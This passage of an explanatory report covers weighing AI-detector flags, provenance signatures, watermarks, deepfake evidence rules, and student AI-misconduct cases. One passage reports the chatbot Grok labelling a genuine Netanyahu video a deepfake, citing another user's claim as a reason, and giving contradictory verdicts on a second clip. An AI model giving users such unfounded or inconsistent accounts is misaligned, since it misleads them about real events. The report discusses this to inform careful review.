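6. Keep both her first view and her final decision, so that a manager can see how often the score changed her mind.

Ziadeh and Knoche cite several studies in which people used AI more appropriately when they formed their own view first. That view may still be wrong. In *Fooling the Mind Twice* (2026), 110 people judged deepfakes, received feedback and then judged them again. They became more accurate, but reversed 28 per cent of their answers on one set of videos and 33 per cent on another, and some of these changes were from right to wrong. They also overestimated their accuracy by about 12 percentage points. A view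 written down before the reviewer sees the score is useful because the score cannot have influenced it, but it is not strong evidence of who wrote an essay.

The evidence in step 3 should give the reviewer new information, such as a draft history or a record of what help the course allowed, in addition to any explanation of the score. Some detectors highlight the sentences that look most like AI writing, but this only shows the reviewer which sentences led to the flag. Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither explanations nor confidence levels significantly affected how well people and AI performed together.

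*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), a trial with clinicians, found that withholding uncertain AI predictions reduced the harm from automation bias overall but led to more false negatives. Some reviewers may treat a missing prediction as a sign that nothing is wrong, so a detector should display "inconclusive" rather than leave the field blank when its result is uncertain.

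The legal tests of meaningful review also require that a reviewer have the authority to dismiss a flag, but that authority is of little use if exercising it takes too much work. Bengio and colleagues describe a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants corrected wrong AI suggestions less often when this took extra effort. Green notes that some agencies require a written justification and a supervisor's approval to overrule an algorithm. If agreeing with it takes only a click, a busy reviewer has a reason to agree. An institution should ask for the same written reasons whether the reviewer upholds a flag or dismisses it.

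### Testing reviewers with planted cases

A manager usually cannot measure a reviewer's accuracy from real cases, because nobody knows the right answers, but can plant cases whose answers are known. Hua and colleagues could tell how people handled the system's errors only because they had planted those errors. A university could plant essays that students wrote before ChatGPT existed but that its detector flags anyway. Each essay would need an ordinary case file under an invented name, and staff would have to withdraw the case before anyone opened disciplinary proceedings.

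The planted essays should include some that a chatbot is known to have written. Otherwise a reviewer could score perfectly by dismissing every flag. Howard and colleagues recommend using the software's actual errors, which tend to be harder to spot than invented ones. Reviewers should know that the queue contains test cases, but not which ones they are.

A handful of cases is too few to judge one reviewer. Suppose a university plants 20 wrong flags among a reviewer's cases and requires her to catch at least eight. A reviewer who catches 60 per cent of wrong flags in the long run would fail about 2 per cent of the time, and one who catches 20 per cent would pass about 3 per cent of the time. With only five planted flags and a pass mark of two, the weaker reviewer would pass about a quarter of the time. A small department could pool its reviewers' results to test the review process as a whole,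 as ETS could have done with the listeners who checked its voice matches.

If most reviewers miss the planted errors, the review process is probably at fault. Reviewers may have too little time or no evidence beyond the text. The university should fix the process and repeat the test before relying on the review again.

### What the overrule rate shows

The overrule rate, the share of flags that reviewers dismiss, is much easier to collect. A rate near zero is a warning sign because reviewers may be approving everything without looking. The tool may also be nearly always right, so a manager needs to compare the rate with the share of flags she expects to be wrong.

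Suppose about nine flags in 100 are wrong, as they were for the earlier detector with a 1 per cent false positive rate when one essay in ten was AI-written. A reviewer who catches 60 per cent of wrong flags would dismiss five or six of the 100 on average. She would have only about a 0.4 per cent chance of dismissing none, so dismissing none would strongly suggest that she isn't checking properly. If only one flag in 100 is wrong, she would dismiss none in a batch of 100 about 55 per cent of the time, so dismissing none would be very weak evidence of poor checking.

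A high overrule rate does not prove that a review is good either. Some of the policies in Green's survey treat constant agreement with an algorithm as a sign that nobody is really overseeing it, but he notes that people often overrule algorithms when they should not. A manager who sets a minimum overrule rate may only encourage reviewers to dismiss flags at random. The guessing reviewer in the opening table would meet a 20 per cent target, but she would dismiss 14 correct flags along with six wrong ones.

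## Look for evidence of origin outside the tool

A reviewer needs to know where the item came from, who has handled it since, and what other evidence of its creation exists. Otherwise, the reviewer can only re-examine what the software has already judged. This evidence can confirm a flag or show that it was wrong, and it is just as useful for items that no tool has flagged.

### A false pass and a false alarm

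In 2025 the technology magazine WIRED published a feature by a freelancer called Margaux Blanchard about couples who married inside online games such as Minecraft. Editors grew suspicious when Blanchard could not supply the details their payment system needed and insisted on PayPal or a cheque. MediaPost's *'Wired' And 'Business Insider' Take Down AI-Generated Articles* quotes WIRED's account, in which an editor then ran the story through two AI detectors and both rated it as likely written by a human.

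WIRED removed the story anyway, and at least three other publications took down work under the same name. One of them, the free-speech organisation Index on Censorship, concluded that its article appeared to be AI-written (Tobitt, 2025, *Wired and Business Insider remove ‘AI-written’ freelance articles*). Index based that judgement on circumstantial evidence, and the detectors could conceivably have been right about who wrote the text. But even a correct result would not have shown whether the couples existed. A fact-checker could have found that out by phoning the people in the story, but WIRED admitted that it had skipped a proper check (Tobitt, *Wired says ‘AI-written’ story did not have ‘proper fact-check process’*).

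In March 2026 a chatbot made the opposite mistake with a video of the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu. Rumours of his death had spread during the war with Iran, partly because he seemed to have six fingers in a frame from a press conference. PolitiFact, an American fact-checking site, checked the speech and found five on each hand. Netanyahu then posted a video of himself ordering coffee. The Indian broadcaster NDTV reported that Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, labelled this video a deepfake in a reply to a user on 15 March.

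Grok's reasons were that no such event existed and that the original post described the clip as the work of an advanced, unreleased AI. Neither came from examining the video, and the second repeated another user's claim. Journalists matched the interior to a real café near Jerusalem and found photographs of the visit that the café had posted, according to IBTimes UK's *'Proof-Of-Life' Or Deepfake?*. A forger would have needed the café's help to produce those. When Netanyahu posted another clip, of a meeting with the American ambassador, Grok told one user that it did not show a real meeting and another that it was authentic. The ambassador confirmed that the meeting had happened, NDTV reported.

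### What each kind of evidence can prove

| Evidence | What it can establish | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Original file and device data | Which device and software made the file, and when | Free software can rewrite the data, and a camera's clock may be wrong |
| Custody of the file | Who could have altered or swapped it | The first person to hold it may be the forger |
| Other recordings of the event | That the event took place | Several clips may be copies of one |
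| Draft history | How a text grew | Software can imitate it, and many honest writers keep none |
| The maker's explanation | That she understands the work and how she made it | A cheat can study the work beforehand, and an honest person may be nervous |

Evidence is stronger if the suspected forger could not easily have produced it. A customer can change the date in her own photograph of a dented car, but she doesn't control the tow-truck driver's picture. Contradictions also tend to be more informative than agreement. Someone who falsifies a file's data will try to make it fit the story, so a good fit is only mild support. But a file supposedly from January that was made with software released in June needs an explanation.

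The reviewer should ask for the file from the device that made it, since a forwarded copy has often lost its metadata. She should then ask who has held the file, starting with the person it first came from. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription*, a commentary by Brinsa (2026), describes a federal case in Texas in which a confidential informant gave the government fabricated recordings that led to an indictment. Prosecutors later had the case dismissed, and the fabrication came out in open court only when a judge sentenced the informant for obstruction of justice. Nobody has established that AI made the recordings. Even careful government records could not have revealed the fabrication, because they would have covered only what happened after the informant handed the recordings over.

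Making something also leaves records that its maker may forget about. In a Texas lawsuit over a 2020 factory explosion, the manufacturer 3M hired an engineer as an expert witness. The other side's lawyers found a five-page ChatGPT output among some 14,000 pages of documents. During the engineer's deposition, 3M's side handed over about 350 pages of chat history, in which he had asked for help to show that 3M was not at fault at all, according to Scarinci Hollenbeck's *How Expert Witness AI Use Ends Up In Discovery* (2026). No detector could have revealed that request, which bears directly on his impartiality, and his impartiality mattered more to the jury than how predictable his prose was.

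### *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield*

California judge Victoria Kolakowski used several of these kinds of evidence in a 2025 housing dispute. In March, the plaintiffs asked her to rule for them without a trial and submitted videos of witnesses, photographs and screenshots of messages in support. She suspected that someone had used AI to make or alter nine of the exhibits, according to Austin's *Deepfake Videos and Images Lead to Terminating Sanctions*. The plaintiffs were representing themselves, though some news reports blamed lawyers.

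Legal Futures' *The next frontier of AI in the courts* describes a pair of videos in which a woman spoke in a monotone, chose odd words and did not pause where a speaker normally would, and in which her mouth did not match her speech. *When The Evidence Is The Suspect* (2026), an article by the Canadian law firm Blakes, adds that another video showed a person in colour against a black and white background, and that the lettering and spacing in some supposed iPhone messages looked wrong.

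Such oddities can have innocent causes. A nervous witness may read a statement in a flat voice, and a poor recording can put the sound out of step with the lips. But the plaintiffs had also submitted a video of the same woman, Geri Haas, that appeared to be genuine. Excerpts from the ruling published by EDRM show that the judge compared it with the suspect videos, which looped and lacked the facial expressions Haas had in the other one. This comparison was much better evidence than a general idea of how people talk on camera.

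At a hearing on 12 June, one of the plaintiffs, Maridol Mendones, said that some of the witnesses in the suspect exhibits had died or were unreachable. The court ordered the plaintiffs to produce the files' metadata and to bring in the person who took the pictures and the people in them, according to Mondaq's *Altered States Of Evidence*. On 11 July the judge ordered the plaintiffs to answer questions about the exhibits in sworn declarations and to explain why the court should not end the case.

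Mendones tried to blame Haas for one of the Haas videos, whose metadata listed an iPhone 6 Plus running version 12.5.5 of Apple's operating system. According to eDiscovery Today's *Deepfake Videos and Images Lead to Terminating Sanctions* (2025), the judge replied that Apple's own AI features, Apple Intelligence, arrived only with version 18 and needed an iPhone 15 Pro or Pro Max. The phone's built-in AI therefore could not explain what was wrong with the video unless the metadata was false, which would mean somebody had tampered with the file.

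The metadata removed an excuse, but it did not prove that AI had made the video, because an old iPhone can record an ordinary video and people can use AI on other devices. The court based its finding of forgery on the metadata together with the comparison between the videos and the plaintiffs' failure to account for the exhibits.

On 9 September the judge imposed a *terminating sanction*, which ends a lawsuit as a penalty for misconduct. She dismissed the case with prejudice, so the plaintiffs cannot bring it again. She had found that AI made at least two exhibits and still suspected many others, but the court lacked the time, money and expertise to examine them all. The plaintiffs asked her to reconsider, arguing that she had not proved the video was AI-generated. She refused on 6 November, according to Briefly's *Judge Horrified as Lawyers Submit Evidence in Court That Was Faked*.

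A better generator would have removed the looping and the mismatched lips, and probably the judge's initial suspicion, but the court would still have lacked confirmation from Geri Haas herself that she had made the statement.

### Signed metadata

Ordinary metadata is easy to change, so camera and software makers have developed a way to sign it. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group. In outline it works like this:

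1. When someone takes a photograph, the camera calculates a *hash*, a short code derived from the file's contents. Changing even one pixel produces a different hash.
2. The camera writes a record, called a *manifest*, with the hash and details such as the time and the model of camera.
3. It signs the manifest with a secret key and attaches a *certificate*, in which a recognised issuer vouches that the key belongs to that kind of device.
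4. If someone edits the picture in software that supports the standard, the software adds a new signed manifest listing the changes and linked to the old one.
5. A person checking the picture uses a program that recalculates the hash, tests the signature and looks up whether it trusts the certificate's issuer.

A valid result means that a particular device or program signed the file and that the file has not changed since. It does not mean that the scene was real, since a camera will sign a photograph of a screen. It usually does not identify a person either. According to C2PA, the basic signature has covered only the hardware or software since version 2.0 of the standard, although people can attach a separate statement of identity.

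This kind of evidence also depends on the camera signing only pictures it took. On 27 August, Nikon (2025) released new software for its Z6III camera that included a signing service based on the standard. About a week later a photographer, Adam Horshack, showed that he could get the camera to sign an image it should have rejected, according to PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III’s C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* (2025). Nikon suspended the service, which was still in a trial phase, and later said it would revoke every certificate it had issued, as Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed* reported.

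Online checking tools still accepted forged pictures after the certificates were revoked, because the usual procedure did not include checking for revocation, according to heise online's *Nikon struggles with security problems in photo authentication*. Nikon could not fix those tools because they belonged to other companies. Cameras that already had the new software also kept signing pictures until their owners next connected them to Nikon's online service.

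The standard allows a signature to stay valid after the camera's certificate expires, so that a news photograph from 2025 does not become suspect in 2030 for that reason alone. But a photograph should be suspect if the maker revoked the certificate because its cameras were signing fakes. A reviewer who relies on a signature should find out whether her checking tool looks for revocations, and search for known faults in the camera model around the date of the signature.

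### Watermarks

A watermark is part of the content itself, so it can survive when a website strips the metadata. Google's is called SynthID. For images, one neural network makes small changes to pixels across the whole picture and another looks for them. Text has no pixels to adjust, so the text version influences which words the model chooses. A simplified version works as follows:

1. The language model calculates how probable each next word is, as usual.
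2. A secret key, combined with the last few words, assigns every candidate word a score of 0 or 1. The scores look random to anyone without the key.
3. The software draws two candidates according to the model's probabilities and keeps the one with the higher score. If they tie, it picks either.
4. To check a text, someone with the key recalculates the scores and counts the 1s.

In human writing, about half the words score 1. In watermarked writing, the winner scores 1 three-quarters of the time if the two draws are different words, and half the time if they are the same word. If the draws differ half the time, 62.5 per cent of the words should score 1, or about 125 in a 200-word text. A human writer would reach 125 by chance about once in 4,000 texts. In a 50-word text, the expected count is about 31, which a human would reach about 6 per cent of the time. The real system gets a clearer signal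 by running many rounds of this contest for each word, but it still needs enough text. The model must also have had some choice of words, and it has little when listing capital cities.

Rewriting or translating a text removes its watermark by replacing the word choices that carry it. A watermark can also mislead a reviewer. If a customer photographs a dent and uses a generative tool to remove a stranger from the background, the picture may be watermarked even though the dent is real.

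Watermarks are becoming more common. Scarinci Hollenbeck reports that Google and Anthropic now watermark AI text under the EU's AI Act. These marks could help show that a particular company's model produced a document, but the checker needs the key for each company's mark, and a student can choose a model that doesn't watermark its text.

### Why a missing mark proves almost nothing

Most genuine photographs carry no signature, and a forger has no reason to add one that exposes him, so a missing signature is not useful evidence that a picture is fake. Suppose, to use invented figures, that 10 per cent of the pictures an insurer receives are fake, and that 5 per cent of the genuine pictures and 1 per cent of the fakes have a valid signature. A picture without a signature then has a 10.4 per cent chance of being fake, barely above the original 10 per cent. A valid signature is useful evidence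 because it lowers that chance to about 2 per cent.

The calculation changes if the insurer controls how pictures are made. Suppose its claims app signs every photograph and 98 per cent of genuine ones arrive with the signature intact. An unsigned picture would then be about 85 per cent likely to be fake. That is a good reason to ask for another photograph, but refusing the claim would still be unfair, because some honest customers will have an old phone or a failed upload. Before treating a missing mark as evidence, an insurer has to measure how often genuine pictures lose it.

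### How American courts authenticate evidence

In US federal courts, Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires the side offering an item to produce enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that the item is what that side claims. A witness's testimony that she took a video is normally enough. The judge does not have to believe her to admit the video, and the jury makes the final decision about whether it is genuine. Under Rule 902, some items, such as newspapers and public records with an official seal, need no witness.

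The committee that drafts the evidence rules has spent three years on two problems with AI. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, by the committee's chair (Furman, 2026), sets out a draft rule for each.

Draft Rule 707 covers evidence that everyone agrees came from AI, which would include a detector's score or a face match. Rule 702 already requires an expert's methods to be reliable, but a party might avoid it by having someone who only ran the system present the result. Under the draft, that party would have to show that the output rests on sufficient data and comes from a reliable method suited to the case, and would ordinarily need an expert to explain the system. Under the accompanying note, judges should consider whether anyone independent of the developer has evaluated the system and whether it has been validated in conditions like those of the case. A lecturer could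 usefully ask both questions about her detector.

The draft Rule 901(c) deals with evidence that one side says is a deepfake. It has two steps:

1. The side making the allegation must present enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that generative AI fabricated the item. Saying "deepfake" is not enough.
2. If it does, the side offering the item must convince the judge that it is more likely than not authentic.

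A witness who recognises the voice on a recording would usually satisfy Rule 901, but her testimony would ordinarily not satisfy the second step, because she may sincerely mistake a good clone for the real voice. The draft leaves open whether a detector's flag would be enough for the first step. If judges accept a flag as enough, the choice of detector and threshold could decide which recordings face the stricter test.

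Neither draft is in force. The committee published an earlier Rule 707 for comment in August 2025, then narrowed it from "machine-generated" evidence to AI and held it back in May 2026. The committee has never published 901(c) for comment, and plans to keep it ready in case deepfakes become common. On 15 October 2026 the committee heard from technology experts on both drafts, but appeared split over 901(c), according to Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026). The experts had trouble distinguishing AI output from ordinary software output, a distinction Rule 707 would require.

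### Are the existing rules enough?

The main argument for waiting is that courts have seen few deepfakes. When the Federal Judicial Center, the courts' research body, surveyed federal judges, only 15 of the 931 who replied had dealt with a deepfake challenge. Esquire Solutions' *Federal Judges Set Bar for Deepfake Evidence Challenges* reports that most would also give little weight to an allegation without supporting evidence, so they already do part of what the draft requires. Mendones was a state case, but it shows that a judge can expose a forgery without a special rule.

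Critics reply that the count misses every fake that nobody challenged. According to the abstract reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Wang, Cerrone & Sevier on the Authentication Illusion* (2026), the rules assume people can tell genuine media from synthetic, or at least recognise when they cannot. Untrained people did poorly at this with the photographs in the legal evidence study. At the October meeting, OpenAI policy adviser Shira Anderson said she did not expect a scientific way of detecting AI images in future, according to N+'s *OpenAI y Meta Advierten al Poder Judicial de EUA Sobre el Riesgo*. New rules are also slow to arrive. In Law360's *Courts' 'Wait And See' On Deepfake Rule Gets Mixed Reviews*, Delfino, a legal scholar who wants judges instead of juries to decide whether evidence is authentic, put the delay at three to five years or more.

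The critics are right that 15 challenges tell us little about the number of fakes, but the draft Rule 901(c) would not catch the unchallenged ones either, because it applies only after someone has found evidence of fabrication. Delfino's proposal has a similar limit if judges are no better than jurors at spotting a fake by eye. Unlike jurors, though, a judge can order people to produce the original file and the witnesses before trial, as Kolakowski did. If Anderson's prediction proves right, such orders will be more important, because it concerns what experts can learn from the image alone.

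### When guilty people call a real recording fake

As people learn that anyone can make a convincing fake, a guilty person can more plausibly dismiss a real recording as fake. Lawyers call this the *liar's dividend*. In a Canadian case, *R. v. Flett*, the accused argued that the court should exclude Snapchat videos of them brandishing a handgun unless the prosecution proved that the videos were real and unaltered. The court refused, finding that they had merely raised the "spectre of AI". It also relied on testimony that the people in the videos looked the way the accused did when police arrested them. Blakes describes two more Canadian cases in which courts rejected such claims based on the surrounding facts, and reports that the country's judicial council has issued guidance to judges on both fakes and false claims that evidence is fake.

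The evidence in *Flett* would be weak if it consisted only of matching faces, because a deepfake copies the face. It would be stronger if it included details a forger was unlikely to know, such as clothes or a recent haircut.

American judges can already stop lawyers from raising general doubts about evidence. In *Lee v. City of Troy* (2021), a federal judge overturned a judgment for the defendant after its lawyer told the jury, without any basis, that the plaintiff's videos were "manufactured". Furman cites the case as a reason not to write a separate rule against the liar's dividend. The first step of the draft Rule 901(c) is meant to stop a bare allegation from forcing the other side to defend every recording.

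Requiring evidence of fakery is harder on an innocent person whom a forger has imitated. She knows that the recording is false because she never said the words, but she may have only a compressed copy, while her accuser has the original and its history. Even Netanyahu, with a government's resources, struggled to persuade people that real videos were real. Alberto Fittarelli of Citizen Lab, a research group in Toronto, said in the group's *Netanyahu Posts ‘Proof of Life’ Video* (2026) that verification is exhausting and not everyone has the means to do it. An employer or university that asks an accused person for reasons to doubt a recording should therefore first give her the original file, its metadata and the name of whoever supplied it.

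## Let the accused person answer: AI-writing cases

When a lecturer suspects that AI wrote an essay, often only the student knows how she produced it. She may have had help from a tutor or used a program that the course allowed. She may also have cheated, and asking about her sources may reveal it. Either way, the institution needs to show her its evidence and hear her answer before it decides.

### A 100 per cent score at Adelphi University

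In August 2024 Orion Newby, who is autistic, started at Adelphi University, a private university in New York State, and joined its support programme for students with conditions such as autism. According to the judgment in the case he later brought, Marber's *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ* (2026), he handed in a history essay on 7 November that he had worked on with a tutor from the programme. Ten days later his professor, Micah Oelze, gave it zero.

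Oelze and Newby met on 20 November, and Oelze asked whether Newby had used Grammarly, a program that corrects grammar but can also generate text. Oelze reported that Newby said yes. According to Newsday, a Long Island newspaper, Newby says he mentioned only help with grammar from his tutors.

Oelze filed a misconduct report that day. Turnitin had scored the essay as 100 per cent AI-generated, though Oelze later told the court that he had not treated this as conclusive. He also thought the essay too advanced for a first-year student, and said it strayed from the course's focus, lacked required details and referred to works he had not assigned. Help from a tutor could account for the advanced vocabulary. The unassigned works are better evidence of AI use, but a student struggling with a question may also look for help in the wrong books.

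Newby denied the accusation in writing and included results from two other detectors, Grammarly's own and ZeroGPT. His parents had run both, and neither gave the essay any chance of being AI-written. On 3 December the university's academic integrity officer, Michael LaCombe, sent Newby a notice stating that Oelze had found him responsible. Oelze emailed Newby the next day to say he had expected LaCombe's team to consider the file and make its own decision.

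The university ordered Newby to attend a plagiarism workshop, and a second offence could have led to suspension or expulsion. He asked to appeal, and LaCombe refused two days later, writing that a group of faculty had reviewed the report and found the evidence good enough.

In January 2026 the judge, Randy Sue Marber, annulled the finding and the refusal, and ordered Adelphi to clear Newby's record. She gave four main reasons:

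- Oelze's email undermined the report on which the university had based everything else.
- The university's conduct code promised accused students an adviser of their choice, and Newby had not had one.
- The code also promised a meaningful opportunity to be heard, but LaCombe had not considered the two contrary detector results.
- LaCombe issued the finding and also handled the appeal, which made the right of appeal meaningless.

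The first reason is the most debatable. Oelze's email shows that he expected someone else to decide, but the passages in the judgment do not show that he had changed his mind about the essay. The other reasons rest on the university's written promises. Adelphi argued that only its separate academic integrity code applied, but Marber found nothing in the conduct code that excluded plagiarism cases.

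The two contrary results were weak evidence because the parents could choose which detectors to run and which results to send. LaCombe could have given these results little weight and explained why in a paragraph.

### What the court did not decide

When a New York court reviews discipline at a private university, it asks only whether the university acted arbitrarily and whether it substantially followed its own rules. Marber therefore did not rule on who wrote the essay or whether Turnitin's detector is reliable.

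Several accounts misreport the case. CBS News' *Adelphi student Orion Newby sues over AI plagiarism accusation and wins* wrongly says the court found that Newby did not use AI to cheat. Plagiarism Today's *Adelphi Student Wins AI Plagiarism Lawsuit* (2026) says the judge found the allegations "completely false", but Newby wrote those words in his reply to the university. Guidance from the law firm Steptoe, *AI and plagiarism in higher education*, mentions a misconduct hearing before the university's finding. The judgment describes no such hearing, and Newby complained that he had not had a fair chance to be heard.

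Adelphi skipped the steps most likely to show whether Newby had cheated, so the ruling does not suggest that he escaped on a technicality. It is also not evidence that Turnitin was wrong about the essay. His mother told Newsday that the family had spent six figures on legal costs, and at that price, few students with the same complaint will go to court.

### Months of waiting at Australian Catholic University

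*University wrongly accuses students of using artificial intelligence to cheat* (Bergin, 2025), an investigation for the Australian broadcaster ABC, describes similar problems on a much larger scale. Internal documents showed that Australian Catholic University (ACU) had registered nearly 6,000 cases of alleged misconduct in 2024, about 90 per cent of them related to AI. A summary above the article gives this figure as the number of students, but one student can have several cases.

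The university called the figures "substantially overstated" but did not tell the ABC how many students it had wrongly accused. It said it had dismissed about a quarter of referrals and that about half of *confirmed* breaches involved AI. These statements are hard to reconcile with the documents. Of 6,000 referrals, only about 600 would have concerned something other than AI. If the university dismissed 1,500 and confirmed the other 4,500, about 2,250 of the confirmed breaches would not have involved AI. The figures could still agree if many cases ended in neither a dismissal nor a confirmed breach, or if the university often accused students of using AI but then found they had broken a different rule.

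The share of students who were innocent may be higher or lower than the quarter of cases that ACU dismissed, because some students in those cases may have cheated without leaving enough evidence, and some of the findings that ACU upheld may have been wrong.

Madeleine, a nursing student, was on her final placement when ACU emailed her about an "Academic Integrity Concern". The university took six months to clear her, and until then her transcript read "results withheld". She is convinced that this contributed to her missing out on a graduate job. Nobody can confirm that without knowing how employers chose, but an employer could reasonably prefer an applicant with a complete transcript.

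A report marked a paramedic student's essay as 84 per cent AI-written. He gave the university dozens of pages to show how he had done the work. When he asked for more evidence against him, the university sent him the same essay without the highlighting. Integrity officers also asked students for handwritten notes and internet search histories. The university says it no longer does this.

ACU told the ABC that it immediately dismissed any case that rested on Turnitin's AI score alone. Emails and documents that Bergin obtained suggest that the university regularly relied on the score alone, and the paramedic student's account is hard to reconcile with immediate dismissal. ACU switched the tool off on 17 March 2025, having known about problems with it for more than a year. Its notice to staff, *Turnitin AI indicator tool* (2025), presented the switch-off as a pilot and told lecturers to provide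 supporting evidence with any future referral.

### A case the school won

In December 2023, two students at Hingham High School in Massachusetts gave their history teacher a script for a short documentary about the basketball player Kareem Abdul-Jabbar. Turnitin flagged parts of it as AI-generated. One student's parents later sued. Levenson's *Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2024), the court's ruling in *Harris v. Adams*, describes what the teacher did after the flag.

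She opened the document's revision history and found that someone had pasted in large portions of the script. The student had spent about 52 minutes in the document, while others in the class had spent seven to nine hours in theirs. The footnotes cited books that do not exist, one of them by "Jane Doe". On 20 December she showed him the Turnitin result and the revision history. The next day he told the head of social studies that he had copied text from Grammarly, and in a second meeting he described the prompt he had typed. The school met his parents on 22 December.

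The school gave the student zero on two of the project's six parts and a Saturday detention, but let him start again on a new topic. His parents argued that the handbook did not mention AI and that he had been confused about the rules. Levenson, a federal magistrate judge, refused to order the school to change his grade or record while the case went on. He pointed out that the handbook banned unauthorised technology, and that the student had described his English lesson on AI as "an academic honesty point".

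| | Newby at Adelphi | Paramedic student at ACU | Student at Hingham |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector | 100 per cent AI | 84 per cent AI | Several tools flagged the script |
| Record of the writing | None cited in the judgment | Dozens of pages from the student | Pasted text, 52 minutes in the document |
| Other signs in the text | Vocabulary, missing details, unassigned works | None offered when he asked | Invented books |
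| Student's answer | Denied using AI | Denied using AI | Admitted it and described the prompt |

Without the detector's score, Hingham would still have had a strong case. Adelphi would have had only a professor's opinion of an essay written with a tutor's help, and ACU, on the student's account, would have had no evidence. Some of Hingham's evidence was ambiguous too. The student worked with a partner, so the script may have taken longer than the 52 minutes recorded, and a student who writes elsewhere and pastes in the result leaves a similar revision history. The invented books and the detailed admission are much harder to explain innocently.

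The outcomes also differed partly because different law applied. Newby's lawyers could point to rules that Adelphi had broken. The Hingham parents conceded that the school had broken no established rule on procedure, so they had to argue that its conduct was bad enough to "shock the conscience", a test that plaintiffs rarely meet. The Hingham ruling was also preliminary, and the family's lawyer said the case would continue (Meyer, 2024, *Judge denies motion for preliminary injunction in AI case involving Hingham student*).

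A court in Dubai upheld a master's student's dismissal partly because his thesis contained fabricated references, as Ali reported in *AI controversy costs Dubai student his place in master's programme*. But in summer 2026 the Dutch Council of State cleared a student of fraud whose thesis contained material that AI had made up, while ruling against two others, according to Cursor's *AI use in a thesis is not always fraud, highest court rules* (2026). A made-up source is good evidence of careless AI use, but whether it also proves fraud depends on what the rules allowed and what the student intended.

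### What an interview can show

The Hingham interview was useful because the teachers learned exactly what the student had done. In other cases, interviews have created new misunderstandings. Aformeziem describes a non-native English speaker at an English university who told a misconduct panel about looking up synonyms on Google. The panel recorded this as a confession of paraphrasing with AI. The student complained to the Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA), the student complaints body for England and Wales, which partly upheld the complaint.

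Grammarly causes the same trouble. "Yes, I used Grammarly" could mean that a student corrected her commas or that she had it write the whole script. An interviewer should ask which functions she used, on which sentences, and whether she thought the course allowed them. A recording or an agreed note would also prevent disputes like the one between Newby and Oelze over what was said.

Delaying an interview makes it less informative, because honest students also forget their work. OIA's *AI and academic misconduct* (2025) summarises a complaint from an international student who received a mark of zero after failing to show a good understanding of the submitted work. The student said that a long gap between submission and interview had affected their recall. The OIA found the complaint justified.

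The invented figures below show the effect of such a delay. They start with a flag that is 65 per cent likely to be right, as in the earlier example where 2 per cent of essays were AI-written.

| Time of interview | Honest students who cannot explain the essay | Cheats who cannot explain it | Probability of cheating if she cannot explain it | Probability if she can |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within a week | 10 per cent | 60 per cent | 92 per cent | 45 per cent |
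| Three months later | 40 per cent | 70 per cent | 76 per cent | 48 per cent |

A poor interview after three months is much weaker evidence of cheating than a poor one within a week. A good interview is also far from proof of innocence in this example, because many cheats will have read their essays carefully before the meeting.

Nerves or a disability can also make an honest student look evasive. Newby has language and auditory processing disorders, so a fair interview might have let him see the questions in advance or answer in writing. A disability may affect the essay too. *U. Mich. Student's AI Bias Claims Survive In Part* (Dorsey, 2026) reports that in November 2026 a federal judge let a University of Michigan student pursue discrimination claims over an AI accusation. The student says her instructors mistook writing traits associated with anxiety and obsessive-compulsive disorder for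 signs of AI. The court has not yet decided whether she is right.

### A fair procedure

These cases point to a procedure that most institutions could follow.

1. **Give notice with the evidence.** Tell the student which rule she may have broken and what the assignment allowed. Send her the full detector report, the tool's error rates and every other reason for suspicion. She should have time to prepare and, as Adelphi had promised, be able to bring an adviser.
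2. **Interview her about the work, and soon.** Ask why she chose an argument, where she found a source and what she cut. The interviewer should start with open questions and put the score to her later, so that she does not spend the meeting arguing about software.
3. **Weigh her drafts if she has them, but do not require them.** Many honest writers keep none. In another case from the OIA, a postgraduate offered earlier versions of an essay and the correct details of sources that the university had thought were invented. The university still upheld the accusation. A panel that rejects such evidence should say what is wrong with it. It should not ask for search histories, which may reveal a student's health problems or religion.
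4. **State the standard of proof, and make the institution meet it.** Under Adelphi's code, a finding needed a preponderance of the information, meaning that misconduct was more likely than not. This treats a wrongful finding as no worse than a missed cheat. If a panel upheld 100 accusations that were each 60 per cent likely to be right, about 40 would be wrong. As calculated earlier, a university that regards false accusations as nine times as bad should require about 90 per cent.
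5. **Do not punish her before there is a finding.** Oelze gave Newby's essay zero three days before they met to discuss it. A university can hold back the disputed mark while it releases the others, and set a deadline after which the mark goes out unless it has made a finding.
6. **Give written reasons that answer her evidence.** These would have shown whether LaCombe had considered the other detector results.
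7. **Send the appeal to somebody new.** That person should be able to look at the evidence afresh and overturn the finding.

The last rule made a visible difference to Mark Pieterson, a student at the University of Houston-Downtown whose music professor gave him an F for journal entries and posts that the professor considered AI-generated. FOX 26's *Senior at UH Downtown prevails after being accused of handing in assignments* reports that Pieterson first had to appeal to the same professor, who rejected the appeal. The department chair also ruled against him, but a committee of four deans ruled in his favor because they doubted the reliability and consistency of the evidence. The deans may simply have been more lenient, but having the accuser hear the first appeal did little for Pieterson except delay the outcome.

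A deadline matters because the investigation itself is distressing. White and Curtis (2026), in *Students experience extreme anxiety when accused of academic misconduct*, studied the emotional effects of formal investigations on students at two Australian universities and recommend keeping investigations as short as possible. The objection to releasing results is stronger for nursing and paramedic courses, where a student who cheated might treat patients before the university finishes investigating. A university could investigate those cases first, or quickly test the student's knowledge of the disputed subject under supervision.

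### When there is nobody to appeal to

Outside education, an accused writer may have no formal way to contest the accusation. Sally McGraw, a ghostwriter with more than 20 years' experience, sent a writing sample to a prospective client who wanted someone to develop a book proposal. The client emailed back that several AI detectors had flagged it. McGraw told her that she had written every word, but did not press the point because she considered the job minor. She was paid for her samples, according to NPR, but believes she lost the full proposal because of the detectors.

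The client gave NPR a different account. She confirmed that she had screened the work for AI, but said the results were not decisive and that she chose another writer for experience and fit. Both women may be sincere. A flag may make a client think less of a sample without realizing why, and may also lead a writer who hears about it to overlook other reasons for losing a job.

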